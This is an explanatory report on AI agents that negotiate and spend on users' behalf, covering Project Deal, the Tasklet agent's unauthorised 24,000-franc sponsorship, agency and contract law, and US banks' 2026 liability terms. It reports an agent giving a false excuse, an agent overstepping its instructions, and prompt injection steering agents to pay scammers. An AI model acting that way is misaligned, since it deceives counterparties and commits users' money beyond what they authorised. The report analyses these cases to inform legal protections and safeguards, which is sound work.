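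Even so, agents got better results when users were involved. A party earned 13.7% more on average when a user took part than when its agent had only a written description of what the user wanted. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real input only at the start, and it disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". Project Deal most resembles the version with input only at the start, since its participants gave an interview and then had no further input. They might have done better if their agents had consulted them during the bargaining, and those with Haiku might have benefited most, since Haiku 4.5 had the largest gain of the eight models Pan and colleagues tested. But another AI model played the user in these games, and real people would probably be less patient.

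The best way to check an agent's prices is to compare them with an independent source. Before selling the bike, Celine could look up what similar bikes had sold for or ask a different model for an estimate. She could then give the agent a sensible minimum price instead of relying on it to find one. This would be worth the effort for a car but hardly for a $12 item.

### Trading among strangers

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, spending money their employer had given them. They were probably more comfortable with agents than most people are, and a bad trade cost them little. Nearly half said they would pay for a similar service, but that is weak evidence of how many members of the public would.

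They also had good reason to keep their word, since anyone who refused to hand over the ruby would have had to face the buyer at work. The 186 completed deals show that agents can reach agreements people are willing to honour, but the share honoured would probably be lower on a public site, where strangers sometimes fail to turn up or try to renegotiate at the door. The experiment did not test whether the deals were legally binding.

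The participants also had little reason to deceive each other. Celine's agent volunteered that the bike was old and needed work. A stranger might tell an agent to leave that out, or try to manipulate the buyer's agent. In Project Deal, Anthropic's employees couldn't talk to each other's agents once trading had begun. They were less restrained with the company's AI shopkeeper, which they could message directly. Anthropic reported that they goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

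Some of the agents' behavior would be riskier in other deals. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The false excuse did no harm here, but a false statement about a car's service history could cost the buyer thousands of dollars.

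The advantage of having a stronger model seems more likely to hold up outside the office, because Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and goods. In their experiment, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was buying, but changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was selling. Anthropic's employees both bought and sold, and had the same chance of getting the better model. Ordinary shoppers could fare worse than Project Deal suggests, because in most shops the customer only buys and the seller can probably afford the stronger agent.

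Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets run by agents could make inequality worse. They suggest designing these markets to counter that, for instance by using auctions to share out resources fairly. Without such rules, people who can't pay for the best model could lose a little on every deal, which could add up to much more than $14 over a year of groceries and rent.

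Anthropic is now considering how its agents should deal with opponents whose interests conflict with their users'. According to 凤凰网科技, the company has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. It has explored the idea of having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

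## When a software agent's agreement binds its user

The bargains in Project Deal were worth an average of about $22, so nobody had much reason to ask whether a court would enforce them. In January 2026, an agent made a promise big enough to raise that question. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, wanted to give a speech at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he asked his agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent ran on Tasklet, a service that can send emails and text messages for its user.

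The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that overnight the agent searched online for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least a coffee with someone Heyneman would like to meet. Heyneman woke to find that, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, the agent had gone against his instructions and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

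He couldn't pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. The story mentions no lawsuit and doesn't make clear whether he ever legally owed the $31,000.

A spending cap on a card wouldn't have helped that night, because no money moved. Any agent that can send messages can make a promise. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, suggested letting the agent draft any number of emails but requiring confirmation before it sends one.

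### Actual and apparent authority

A binding commitment is an agreement that the other party can hold the principal to. To decide whether a human representative's deal binds the principal, American courts ask what authority the representative had.

Actual authority is permission that the principal has given, in words or by implication. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, bases it on what the representative could reasonably believe the principal wanted. If Heyneman had given a human assistant the same instructions, the assistant would have had actual authority to ask for a speaking slot and probably to accept a free one, but not to buy a sponsorship.

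Apparent authority arises when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose a company makes someone its head of purchasing but privately tells him to spend no more than $5,000 at a trade fair. A supplier who sells him $8,000 of ordinary stock can usually hold the company to the deal, because the company gave him the job title. A stranger who printed his own business cards could not bind the company, however convincing the cards were. The draper in *Debenham v Mellon* lost for a similar reason, because the husband had done nothing to suggest that his wife could buy on his credit.

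The businessman in Switzerland could argue that Heyneman had sent the agent to negotiate for him, and that paying for a sponsorship is a plausible way to get a speaking slot. Heyneman could reply that $31,000 is a lot for a tiny company to promise by text message, and that a careful organiser would have asked for a signature.

It is also unclear whether the businessman knew he was texting software. If he thought he was texting Heyneman, he would have had no reason to think about authority. The message would have looked like Heyneman's own promise, and courts generally judge a promise by how it would look to a reasonable person who received it.

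Someone can also approve an unauthorised deal after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. They can do this by saying yes or by knowingly keeping the benefits. If Heyneman had given a speech as a sponsor, it would have been hard for him to refuse the bill. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, which isn't quite the same as saying he had never agreed. Anyone in his position should also say quickly that they never agreed.

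### Why the law calls software a tool

In law, an agent has to be a person or an organisation. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. One practical reason is that a human representative who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer, points out that software can't do this, because it is not a legal person and can't be liable for anything. Regulators seem to take a similar view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

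Calling an agent a tool stops users from blaming the software, but it may also leave them with a weaker defence. An employer whose clerk ignores a spending limit can argue that the clerk had no authority, while someone who types an extra zero can only plead a mistake. On a strict version of the tool view, the promise of 24,000 francs was Heyneman's own message, and his instructions to the agent were a private matter. If a court compared the agent to a human assistant, those instructions would protect him unless he had led the businessman to believe the agent had wider authority.

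### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American rules on this point are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that takes effect only in states that adopt it. According to Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have done so. New York instead has its own law on electronic signatures, which doesn't mention electronic agents, though its courts might fill the gap with the E-SIGN Act, a similar federal law.

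The drafters had in mind systems such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. They defined an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a message, without a person reviewing it. That seems to describe Heyneman's agent well. In their comments, the drafters also anticipated software that learns from experience and acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition if such software arrived.

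Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a person can form one too. The Massachusetts General Court adopted the rule about two electronic agents word for word in its *Section 14*. If the law of a state with this rule applied to the Davos deal, Heyneman couldn't get out of it just because he had been asleep. A court might apply Swiss law instead, since the businessman was in Switzerland.

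However, section 14 provides only that a contract *may* arise when an agent agrees to something, and leaves ordinary contract law to decide whether one did. The drafters are blunter in their introduction, where they state that the actions of such programs will bind the people who use them. But section 9 of the Act makes the effect of a message depend on its context and the surrounding circumstances. The drafters illustrate that section with a computer that orders goods "within particular parameters", while Heyneman's agent went outside the ones he had set.

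The idea that an agent's user intended the contract raises a further difficulty. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. In the carmaker's case, one company does both. Proskauer notes that with an AI agent, the developer does most of the programming and the user may only type a sentence. The developer and the user may also want different things, for instance if the developer has built the agent to favour a partner's shop. Proskauer doubts that this alone would let a user shift responsibility to the developer, but thinks a larger conflict of interest might raise harder questions.

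### When a person can undo an error

Section 10 of the Act, which covers errors in messages between the parties, gives people a right to undo their own mistakes but much less protection against mistakes by their agents. The table applies the section to someone who wants 100 notebooks and ends up ordering 1,000.

| How the error happened | Can the buyer undo the order? |
|---|---|
| The buyer typed 1,000 on an automated shop site that gave no chance to correct it | Yes, if they tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and have not benefited from them |
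| The buyer typed 1,000 and also approved a confirmation screen showing it | Only under the contract or other law, such as the law of mistake |
| Both sides had agreed to use a checking procedure; the buyer followed it, but the shop skipped it and so missed the error | Yes |
| The buyer's own agent ordered 1,000 by mistake, and the two sides had agreed no checking procedure | Only under the contract or other law, such as the law of mistake |

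A contract can't remove the right in the first row. Stern and Greenwood interpret that right broadly in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. They suggest that customers could reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error, so they advise companies that offer agents to build in a review step.

The advice is good, but the Act doesn't seem to go that far. The first row covers an error that a person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the drafters' comments exclude errors made by the agent itself. A customer might argue that a shopping agent counts as someone else's because it belongs to the company that provides it. That argument could help a customer who mistyped an instruction to the agent, though the shop would probably object that the agent, not the shop's system, failed to offer a correction. It wouldn't help if the customer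 typed 100 and the agent ordered 1,000. Stern and Greenwood call the implications of these rules largely untested.

Confirmation screens are also less useful when an agent approves them. The drafters wanted shops to install these screens, and a shop that does so escapes the rule in the first row. The screens were meant to safeguard people, but they protect only the shop when an agent approves them, because the buyer never sees them.

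Section 10 would do little to help Heyneman. As far as is known, he and the organisers hadn't agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and he didn't mistype anything on their website. He would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and seriously affect the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or the contract must be so unfair that a court shouldn't enforce it.

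In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. Normally the French hotel would not know about the mistake. But if the agent left a note mentioning the conference in Texas, the hotel might have reason to know.

Heyneman could probably show that he had mistakenly assumed his agent wouldn't spend $31,000 and that the mistake mattered. It would be harder to show that he hadn't accepted the risk of that mistake, because he had let the agent negotiate unsupervised. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are so well known for ignoring instructions that people accept the risk by using them. Whether the businessman should have suspected a mistake would depend on the text messages. If the agent had written earlier that Heyneman had no money for a sponsorship, the businessman should have wondered why it suddenly agreed to one. Otherwise,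 someone selling sponsorships had little reason to be suspicious of a buyer.

The test is harder to apply when the other side is also software, because a program can't have reason to know anything. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled them. It argued that the winning trader must have known that the losing side was mistaken. The court looked at what the programmer of the winning trader's software had known, and the majority decided that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades.

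That approach suited a program that followed fixed rules. The people who build a shop's AI agent may have little idea what it will agree to, let alone whether a customer's agent will misunderstand it. American law requires only that the other side had *reason* to know of the mistake, which may be easier to prove. A court could ask, for instance, whether the shop should have set its software to query an order for 1,000 notebooks from a household.

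### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada offered these fares only to people who applied before travelling, and it refused his claim.

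Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada blamed the chatbot, which it described as legally distinct from the company. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one part of the site against another.

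Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, concludes that whatever your agent says, you said. That is a sensible rule for companies, but it is broader than the Air Canada decision. The tribunal found that the airline had carelessly given wrong information to a customer who reasonably relied on it, not that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. A small claims tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

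The case applies best to an agent that sells things for its user. Suppose Celine's agent told buyers that her folding bike needed no repairs, and someone paid $65 for it and then had to spend $40 on the brakes. After *Moffatt*, arguing that the agent was responsible for its own claim would not help her. The buyer might still need a different legal basis for a complaint, since a person selling one old bike doesn't owe strangers the same care as an airline owes its passengers.

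The Air Canada case carries over less well to an agent that promises its user's money. Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own website and could have tested its answers about fares. It could also spread the cost of an occasional error over millions of tickets. Heyneman had far less control over his agent, and $31,000 was more than he could pay. An event organiser can also easily ask a sponsor to sign a form, whereas a grieving passenger has no good way to check an airline's policy except to ask the airline.

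Knowing that the other party is using software might also affect what a person can reasonably believe. According to Vonk, European Union rules have required companies since 2 August 2026 to make clear when a person is dealing with an AI system. A businessman who has read "I am an AI assistant acting for Sebastian Heyneman" has more reason to ask whether Heyneman has approved the cost.

### A limit that changes during the negotiation

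Heyneman's agent went against instructions it had from the start. An agent can also exceed its authority because its limits change partway through a task. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent commit up to $20,000. At 9:00, the agent checks the limit and begins negotiating with a supplier's agent for 30 computer monitors. At 10:30, a manager cuts the limit to $10,000. At 11:00, the agent accepts an offer of $500 per monitor, or $15,000 in total. That is within the limit it checked but $5,000 over the current one.

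The company would have trouble getting out of this deal. If it had told the supplier that the agent could spend up to $20,000, the agent's apparent authority would normally last until the supplier had reason to know that the limit had changed. If the supplier had never heard of any limit, it could still argue that the company had put the agent in charge of buying monitors and that 30 is a normal order. Under Section 14 of the Act, the company can't object that nobody reviewed the deal. Section 10 doesn't help the company, because the agent's acceptance reached the supplier exactly as the agent sent it. The company would also struggle to show that it shouldn't bear the risk, since only the company could have told the agent about the new limit.

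Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", because something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Ordinary code can reread the limit just before the agent accepts, and block the acceptance if the price is too high. That would have stopped the order for monitors, unless the agent had already written "great, we have a deal" in an earlier message. The check therefore has to cover any message that could count as acceptance, not just the formal order.

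An agreement between the companies can make this easier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, recommends that organisations agree beforehand on what terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" mean. If the two companies agreed that only a signed order form was binding, an enthusiastic message would not commit either of them.

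Reid and colleagues also recommend that the principal approve any irreversible or high-value deal before the agent commits to it, and that the parties agree on a period during which high-value deals can be cancelled. These measures are mainly meant to protect against agents that bargain deceptively, but both would also help when a limit has changed.

In the monitor example, a confirmation step would work best if the screen showed both the price and the current limit. A manager who sees only "30 monitors, $15,000" may not notice that the order exceeds the $10,000 limit, especially if someone else lowered it. Waiting for approval also slows the negotiation, and the supplier might sell the monitors to another buyer in the meantime.

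A cooling-off period lets the agent finish the deal at once and gives the company, say, 24 hours to cancel. This would have suited Heyneman, who found out about the sponsorship the next morning. But it helps only if somebody checks the agent's deals before the period ends, and Reid and colleagues note that people can contest or unwind such deals only at human speed. By the time someone cancels an order, the supplier's agent may already have committed to a delivery company and a warehouse to fulfill it.

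Cooling-off periods are also open to abuse. If another supplier offers the monitors for $14,000 that afternoon, the buyer can cancel and save $1,000, even though its agent made no mistake. The first supplier has in effect held its price for a day for free. It could charge a cancellation fee. It could also insist on the same right to cancel, but then the buyer couldn't count on getting the monitors.

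Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods. They don't have to give a reason, so the seller doesn't have to work out whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Exceptions include hotel bookings for particular dates and made-to-order goods. The right covers only people buying for private purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a company founder's sponsorship. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, although many shops accept returns voluntarily.

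### Whether users should have to keep these promises

Sellers need to rely on what an agent agrees to. A shop can't see the instructions a customer has typed into an app. If customers could cancel a deal by claiming the agent had exceeded those instructions, they could keep the good bargains and disown the rest. Honest customers would then pay more. If one in 20 agent purchases fell through and each cancellation cost the shop $20, the shop would need to add about $1 to every sale. It might also refuse to deal with agents at all.

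Users are also the people who choose to delegate, and they get most of the benefit. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent text restaurants and businesses for him, told the New York Times that anyone who has had human employees knows they make mistakes too. Employers generally have to honour the deals their staff make in the ordinary course of the job, which gives them a reason to choose and supervise staff carefully. Users who knew that an agent's promises would bind them might likewise be more careful about letting it negotiate overnight.

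The comparison with employees has limits, though. An employer can interview a clerk, train them for months and ask them what they were thinking, but an ordinary user can't inspect the model, and the developer may change it without asking. A strict rule would also make it more profitable to steer other people's agents. Contract law already lets people out of deals obtained by fraud, so someone who forged board minutes to get free goods couldn't expect a court's help. But agents have proved vulnerable to tactics that aren't fraudulent, such as replying first or choosing the wording most likely to sway a particular model.

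Much also depends on how far the other side has relied on the promise. Suppose Heyneman had withdrawn the next morning, when the organisers had spent $200 on paperwork. Paying them the full $31,000 would have left them far better off than if the agent had never texted anyone. Even when a contract is binding, American courts usually award only the seller's loss, and they expect the seller to take reasonable steps to limit it. If the organisers had found another sponsor for $25,000, they could have claimed about $6,200 at most. If Heyneman had waited until the week of the event, they might have found nobody, and his promise would have cost them much more.

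It therefore seems reasonable for the seller's protection to depend partly on whether the seller checked with the user. For a $12 bag of ping-pong balls, checking wouldn't be worth the trouble, and the user should normally have to keep the bargain. For a $31,000 sponsorship from a company the organisers had never dealt with, one message to Heyneman himself would have been enough, as long as the agent couldn't answer it. If he had said yes, they would have deserved to rely on his answer. *Wanamaker v. Weaver* took much the same approach to a wife shopping on her husband's credit at a store that was new to her.

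A user who does have to pay may want the developer to cover the loss. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the agent's terms of service. The terms of early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did, and some companies also wanted users to cover claims that other people brought against the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms, for instance because the company hid them or they are grossly one-sided. But to recover the loss that way, the user would have to start a second dispute, with a much larger opponent.

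## Who bears the loss: US banks' terms of 2026

Unlike Sebastian Heyneman's agent, which could only promise his money, an agent that can use a bank account or a card can spend its user's money. A customer who wants the money back will probably call the bank first. In October 2026, several large American banks tried to stop outside agents from moving customers' money. By late November, these banks and others had told customers that they were responsible for whatever their agents did.

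### Blocking agents and changing the terms

The banks acted soon after Meta launched Muse in September. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Bank of America indicated on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who would be liable for their payments. It wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts while it built its own tools to protect customers, and warned of thousands of "rogue agents". Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain services read-only access. The brokerage Charles Schwab took a similar position and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

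These restrictions apply to agents that act inside a bank account. An agent that pays a shop by card doesn't need to log in to the bank, so OpenAI could still launch ChatGPT Wallet a month later.

Blocking agents is also difficult if they log in with the customer's password, because the bank may mistake them for the customer. The new terms cover agents that get in anyway. Citi changed its terms after JPMorgan and PNC did, and Citizens made a similar change, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). If a customer gives an outside agent access to a Citi account, the bank now treats everything the agent does as the customer's action, and the customer is responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Citi also cautions customers against using such agents with its website and app, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

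Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. According to its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. The agreement's new Section 15, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer, deeming an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not monitor agents, and the customer is responsible even if an agent acts on manipulated information, as in a prompt injection. The section covers any software that acts for a person or business, even if it has no autonomy, which could include a simple bookkeeping script.

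Customers must also withdraw an agent's access properly and keep proof. Until they notify the bank, they remain responsible for what the agent does. Someone who deletes an agent's app on Friday without telling Wells Fargo could have to pay for a transfer the agent makes on Sunday. The bank can also require customers to register their agents, which would at least help it tell an agent from its user.

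Much of this extends rules that already applied to people. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer could appoint another person, called a delegate, to use an account. The bank treated a delegate's transactions as authorised even if the customer "did not want or intend" them. But customers could choose someone they knew well and limit some users to viewing the account.

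### What federal law protects

Two federal regulations limit how much a customer can lose. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, discusses how both might apply to agents.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer doesn't benefit from it. If a thief steals a card or login and the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, the customer can lose at most $50. After that, the maximum rises to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the customer can lose any amount to later transfers that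 a report would have prevented. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

The main exception concerns anyone the customer gave an "access device", such as a card or a username and password. Suppose a woman gives her brother her debit card to buy $40 of groceries and he spends $400. She is liable for the full $400 unless she had already told the bank that he could no longer use the card. The exception doesn't apply if someone got the card from her through fraud or robbery.

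With a credit card, the customer's maximum loss from unauthorised use is also $50. The official commentary on Regulation Z reduces this to zero for internet orders placed with the card number alone. The card company again has to prove that the customer authorised the charge. But a charge is not unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card.

Customers can also dispute some purchases they did authorise. Regulation Z lets credit card users dispute charges for goods that never arrive or arrive damaged. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own chargeback rules, which also cover debit cards and problems such as counterfeit goods. They also promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised use, which goes beyond what federal law requires.

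| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can lose to a thief under federal law | $50 with a prompt report, more with a late one | $50, or nothing for an online order using only the card number |
| Someone the customer gave access to spends too much | Customer pays, until they notify the bank | Depends on whether that person had authority, including apparent authority |
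| Goods never arrive | Network rules may help if the customer paid by debit card | Regulation Z and network rules may help |
| Goods arrive as described, but the customer didn't want them | Usually no help unless the shop accepts returns | Usually no help unless the shop accepts returns |

A credit card is usually the safer choice, partly because the customer can dispute a bill before paying it, whereas with a debit card the money has already left the account. An agent that looks for the lowest fees might instead choose a payment method based on cryptocurrency, which Regulation E less clearly covers and which may not allow chargebacks. The shopper might not notice the difference until a payment went wrong.

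### What the terms can't take away

A bank can't use its terms to remove these protections from a personal account, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the 1978 law behind Regulation E, doesn't allow agreements to waive the rights it gives consumers. In 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the rules, published guidance on a very similar case, in which a bank's terms removed the liability limits if customers shared their account information with a third party. It concluded that the bank couldn't rely on those terms.

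A bank also can't raise the liability limits because a customer was careless, for instance by trusting a poorly secured agent. For credit cards, an agreement can reduce the customer's liability for unauthorised use but can't increase it beyond what federal law allows.

Wells Fargo's terms allow for these rights because the terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation". But a customer who reads "AT YOUR OWN RISK" in capitals may assume that complaining is pointless. That customer could lose more money, because the Regulation E limits depend on reporting the loss quickly.

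The banks' terms matter more where federal law offers little protection. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so a company like Heyneman's would depend more on its contract with the bank. The regulation's liability limits also don't apply to a payment that the law treats as authorised. A customer's protection therefore depends largely on whether an agent counts as someone the customer has given access to.

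### Is an agent like a brother with your debit card?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. That doesn't necessarily help the customer, however.

The customer would probably have to pay under either of two views a court could take. If the court treated the agent as the customer's tool, the agent's payments would be the customer's own, and a payment that the customer made by mistake is not unauthorised under Regulation E. The court could instead focus on the company that provides the agent, an organisation to which the customer may have given a password. If that company's software spent too much, the customer would be in the same position as the woman whose brother spent $400 on groceries.

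A customer who gave the agent read-only access would have a much better argument. An access device is something that can initiate transfers, and a read-only connection can't. If the agent made a payment anyway, the bank would struggle to show that the customer had given the agent the means to do so. A customer who tells an agent to "only look at my balance" but gives it the full password has much less protection.

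The Consumer Bankers Association says the law is unclear at best, but warns that sharing a login with an agent might make the customer fully liable if the agent exceeds its authority. The banks' new terms adopt much the same position by contract. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services attorneys predict that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

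### Payments the customer never allowed

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login so it can check whether she can afford some building work. The agent then sends a $900 deposit to a builder whose quote she has already rejected. The builder does no work and refuses to return the money. The table compares this case with related ones, assuming that she has a personal account and reports any theft promptly.

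| How the $900 left her account | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood her and paid the builder | She loses $900, because she gave the agent access |
| She had already told the bank that the agent could no longer make transfers, but it paid the builder anyway | The bank bears the $900 |
| A thief stole her login from the agent's provider | She loses at most $50 |
| A web page tricked the agent into paying a scammer | Unclear, but she may well lose $900 |

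In the first case, she could still pursue the builder or the agent's provider, but she would have little chance of recovering the money from the bank, even though she never gave the agent transaction authority for the payment. Credential authority matters more than transaction authority under Regulation E, because the exception for shared access depends on whether she gave the agent her login.

Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 egg order went on a credit card, so Regulation Z would apply. He hadn't approved the purchase, but he had logged Operator in to a shop that had his card on file, so the card company could argue that Operator had implied or apparent authority to use the card. If he kept the eggs, the company could also argue that he had benefited from the purchase.

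Whether the cardholder benefited can matter in court. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim that charges on the account were unauthorised, because he had benefited from the arrangement. Fowler would have had a simpler case if he had refused the delivery and asked OpenAI or Instacart for a refund.

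### Payments by a hijacked agent

Criminals can hijack an agent in two ways, and the law may treat them differently. One way is to steal the customer's login from the agent's provider and use it themselves. They are then making the transfer without her permission, because she gave the login only to the provider. The 2021 guidance treated transfers by hackers with stolen login details as unauthorised, so the usual limits should apply. Citi's term on hacked agents can't remove those limits from a personal account.

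Prompt injection is harder to classify because the criminals never obtain the login. The agent follows their instruction using access that the customer gave it. The customer could argue that the criminals made the transfer, using her agent as they might use a stolen key. The bank could reply that the agent made the transfer and exceeded its authority.

If a court regarded the agent as her tool, the bank's case might be even stronger. Regulation E generally doesn't protect people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer, because they initiated the payment themselves. The court could decide that deceiving someone's agent has the same effect as deceiving the person.

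That would be harsh, because a customer may never see the page that misled her agent, whereas a person who receives a suspicious phone call has some chance of recognising the scam. She also can't test the agent's defences as well as its developer can. Wells Fargo's terms put this risk on her, though federal law would override them if a court found the payment was unauthorised.

She can limit the damage by giving the agent access only to a separate account with little money in it, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends. If the account holds $300 and can't go overdrawn, the agent can't send anyone $900. This works like a permission scope that the bank enforces, and she doesn't have to predict what a criminal will try.

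### The $5,000 holiday that nobody wanted

In many disputes, nobody has stolen anything and the agent had permission to spend. Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. All the payments are authorised, and the companies deliver exactly what the agent ordered.

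Suppose the flights cost $2,200 and the hotel $2,800, and the family paid by credit card. They can't easily claim that the charges were unauthorised, because they gave the agent permission to book a holiday. The usual rule would make them responsible even if they had specified the right weekend and could argue that the agent exceeded its authority by booking another one.

A chargeback for undelivered goods wouldn't help either, since the airline is ready to fly the family on the dates the agent booked. The family might have a claim against the hotel if it had advertised itself as five minutes from the beach. Any claim over the missing bags would depend on whether the airline's agent clearly disclosed that the new fare excluded them. If it did, the family's agent accepted a worse deal, but the airline honored it. If it hid the change, the family could complain to the airline or the card company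 that they had been misled.

Timing could matter more than any of these arguments. Airlines in the United States generally have to let customers cancel within 24 hours if they book directly at least a week before the flight. A family might recover the full $2,200 if it checked the booking that evening, but might get nothing if it waited until the week of departure. Signed records wouldn't change that, but they could help show whether the agent ignored the dates it received.

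Paying through ChatGPT Wallet would leave the family with the same card dispute rights. Wagman points out that those rights don't clearly settle who should pay when the agent's judgment is at fault. Kiplinger reports that in November 2026 American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The family would still need to check whether that protection covered a poorly chosen holiday as well as a simple mistake, such as ordering two televisions instead of one.

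### Fraud, disputes and cheap deposits

Besides not knowing what a customer asked an agent to do, banks have good reason to worry that the customer won't be able to trace money the agent has moved. Bank of America is working with agent providers to prevent this. The money will be much harder to recover if it passes through several accounts before anyone notices.

Agents could also cause many disputes. Attendees at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium worried that a mistake in one popular agent could affect thousands of customers at once. The association's example is an agent that buys 500 apples instead of five. Banks designed their dispute procedures for purchases by people. If a bank had to refund every such order, it would probably recover the cost from all its customers, including those who never use an agent.

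The banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more. Many people never get around to doing this themselves. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, while some other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A $10,000 deposit would earn $10 a year at the average rate and at least $330 at the higher rates.

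JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings, according to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company. Critics can therefore argue that keeping agents out protects the banks' profits as well as their customers. JPMorgan is also building its own cash-moving service, Smart Cash.

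Both concerns can be real, and it is hard to tell from the restrictions which matters more. An agent that can move $10,000 to a better savings account could also send it to a criminal. But a bank concerned only with theft could let agents move money between accounts in the customer's name and require confirmation for transfers to anyone else. It would still need to check who owned each account. The Apollo economist warns that widespread use of agents could harm more than bank profits, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

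Regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, but officials thought the law might need clarification. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting agent losses onto customers through the terms that followed.

### Making someone else pay

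Wagman gives an example of another approach, in which the law could place the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply instead of automatically making customers pay. The candidates include the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company.

If one flight booking in 200 is for the wrong weekend and each mistake costs $2,200, the average loss is $11 per booking. An automatic date check that costs the provider 5 cents and catches four mistakes in five would prevent an average of $8.80 in losses per booking. The user could also spend a minute checking the dates, which costs about 33 cents at $20 an hour. Both checks are worthwhile, but the provider's is cheaper and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it.

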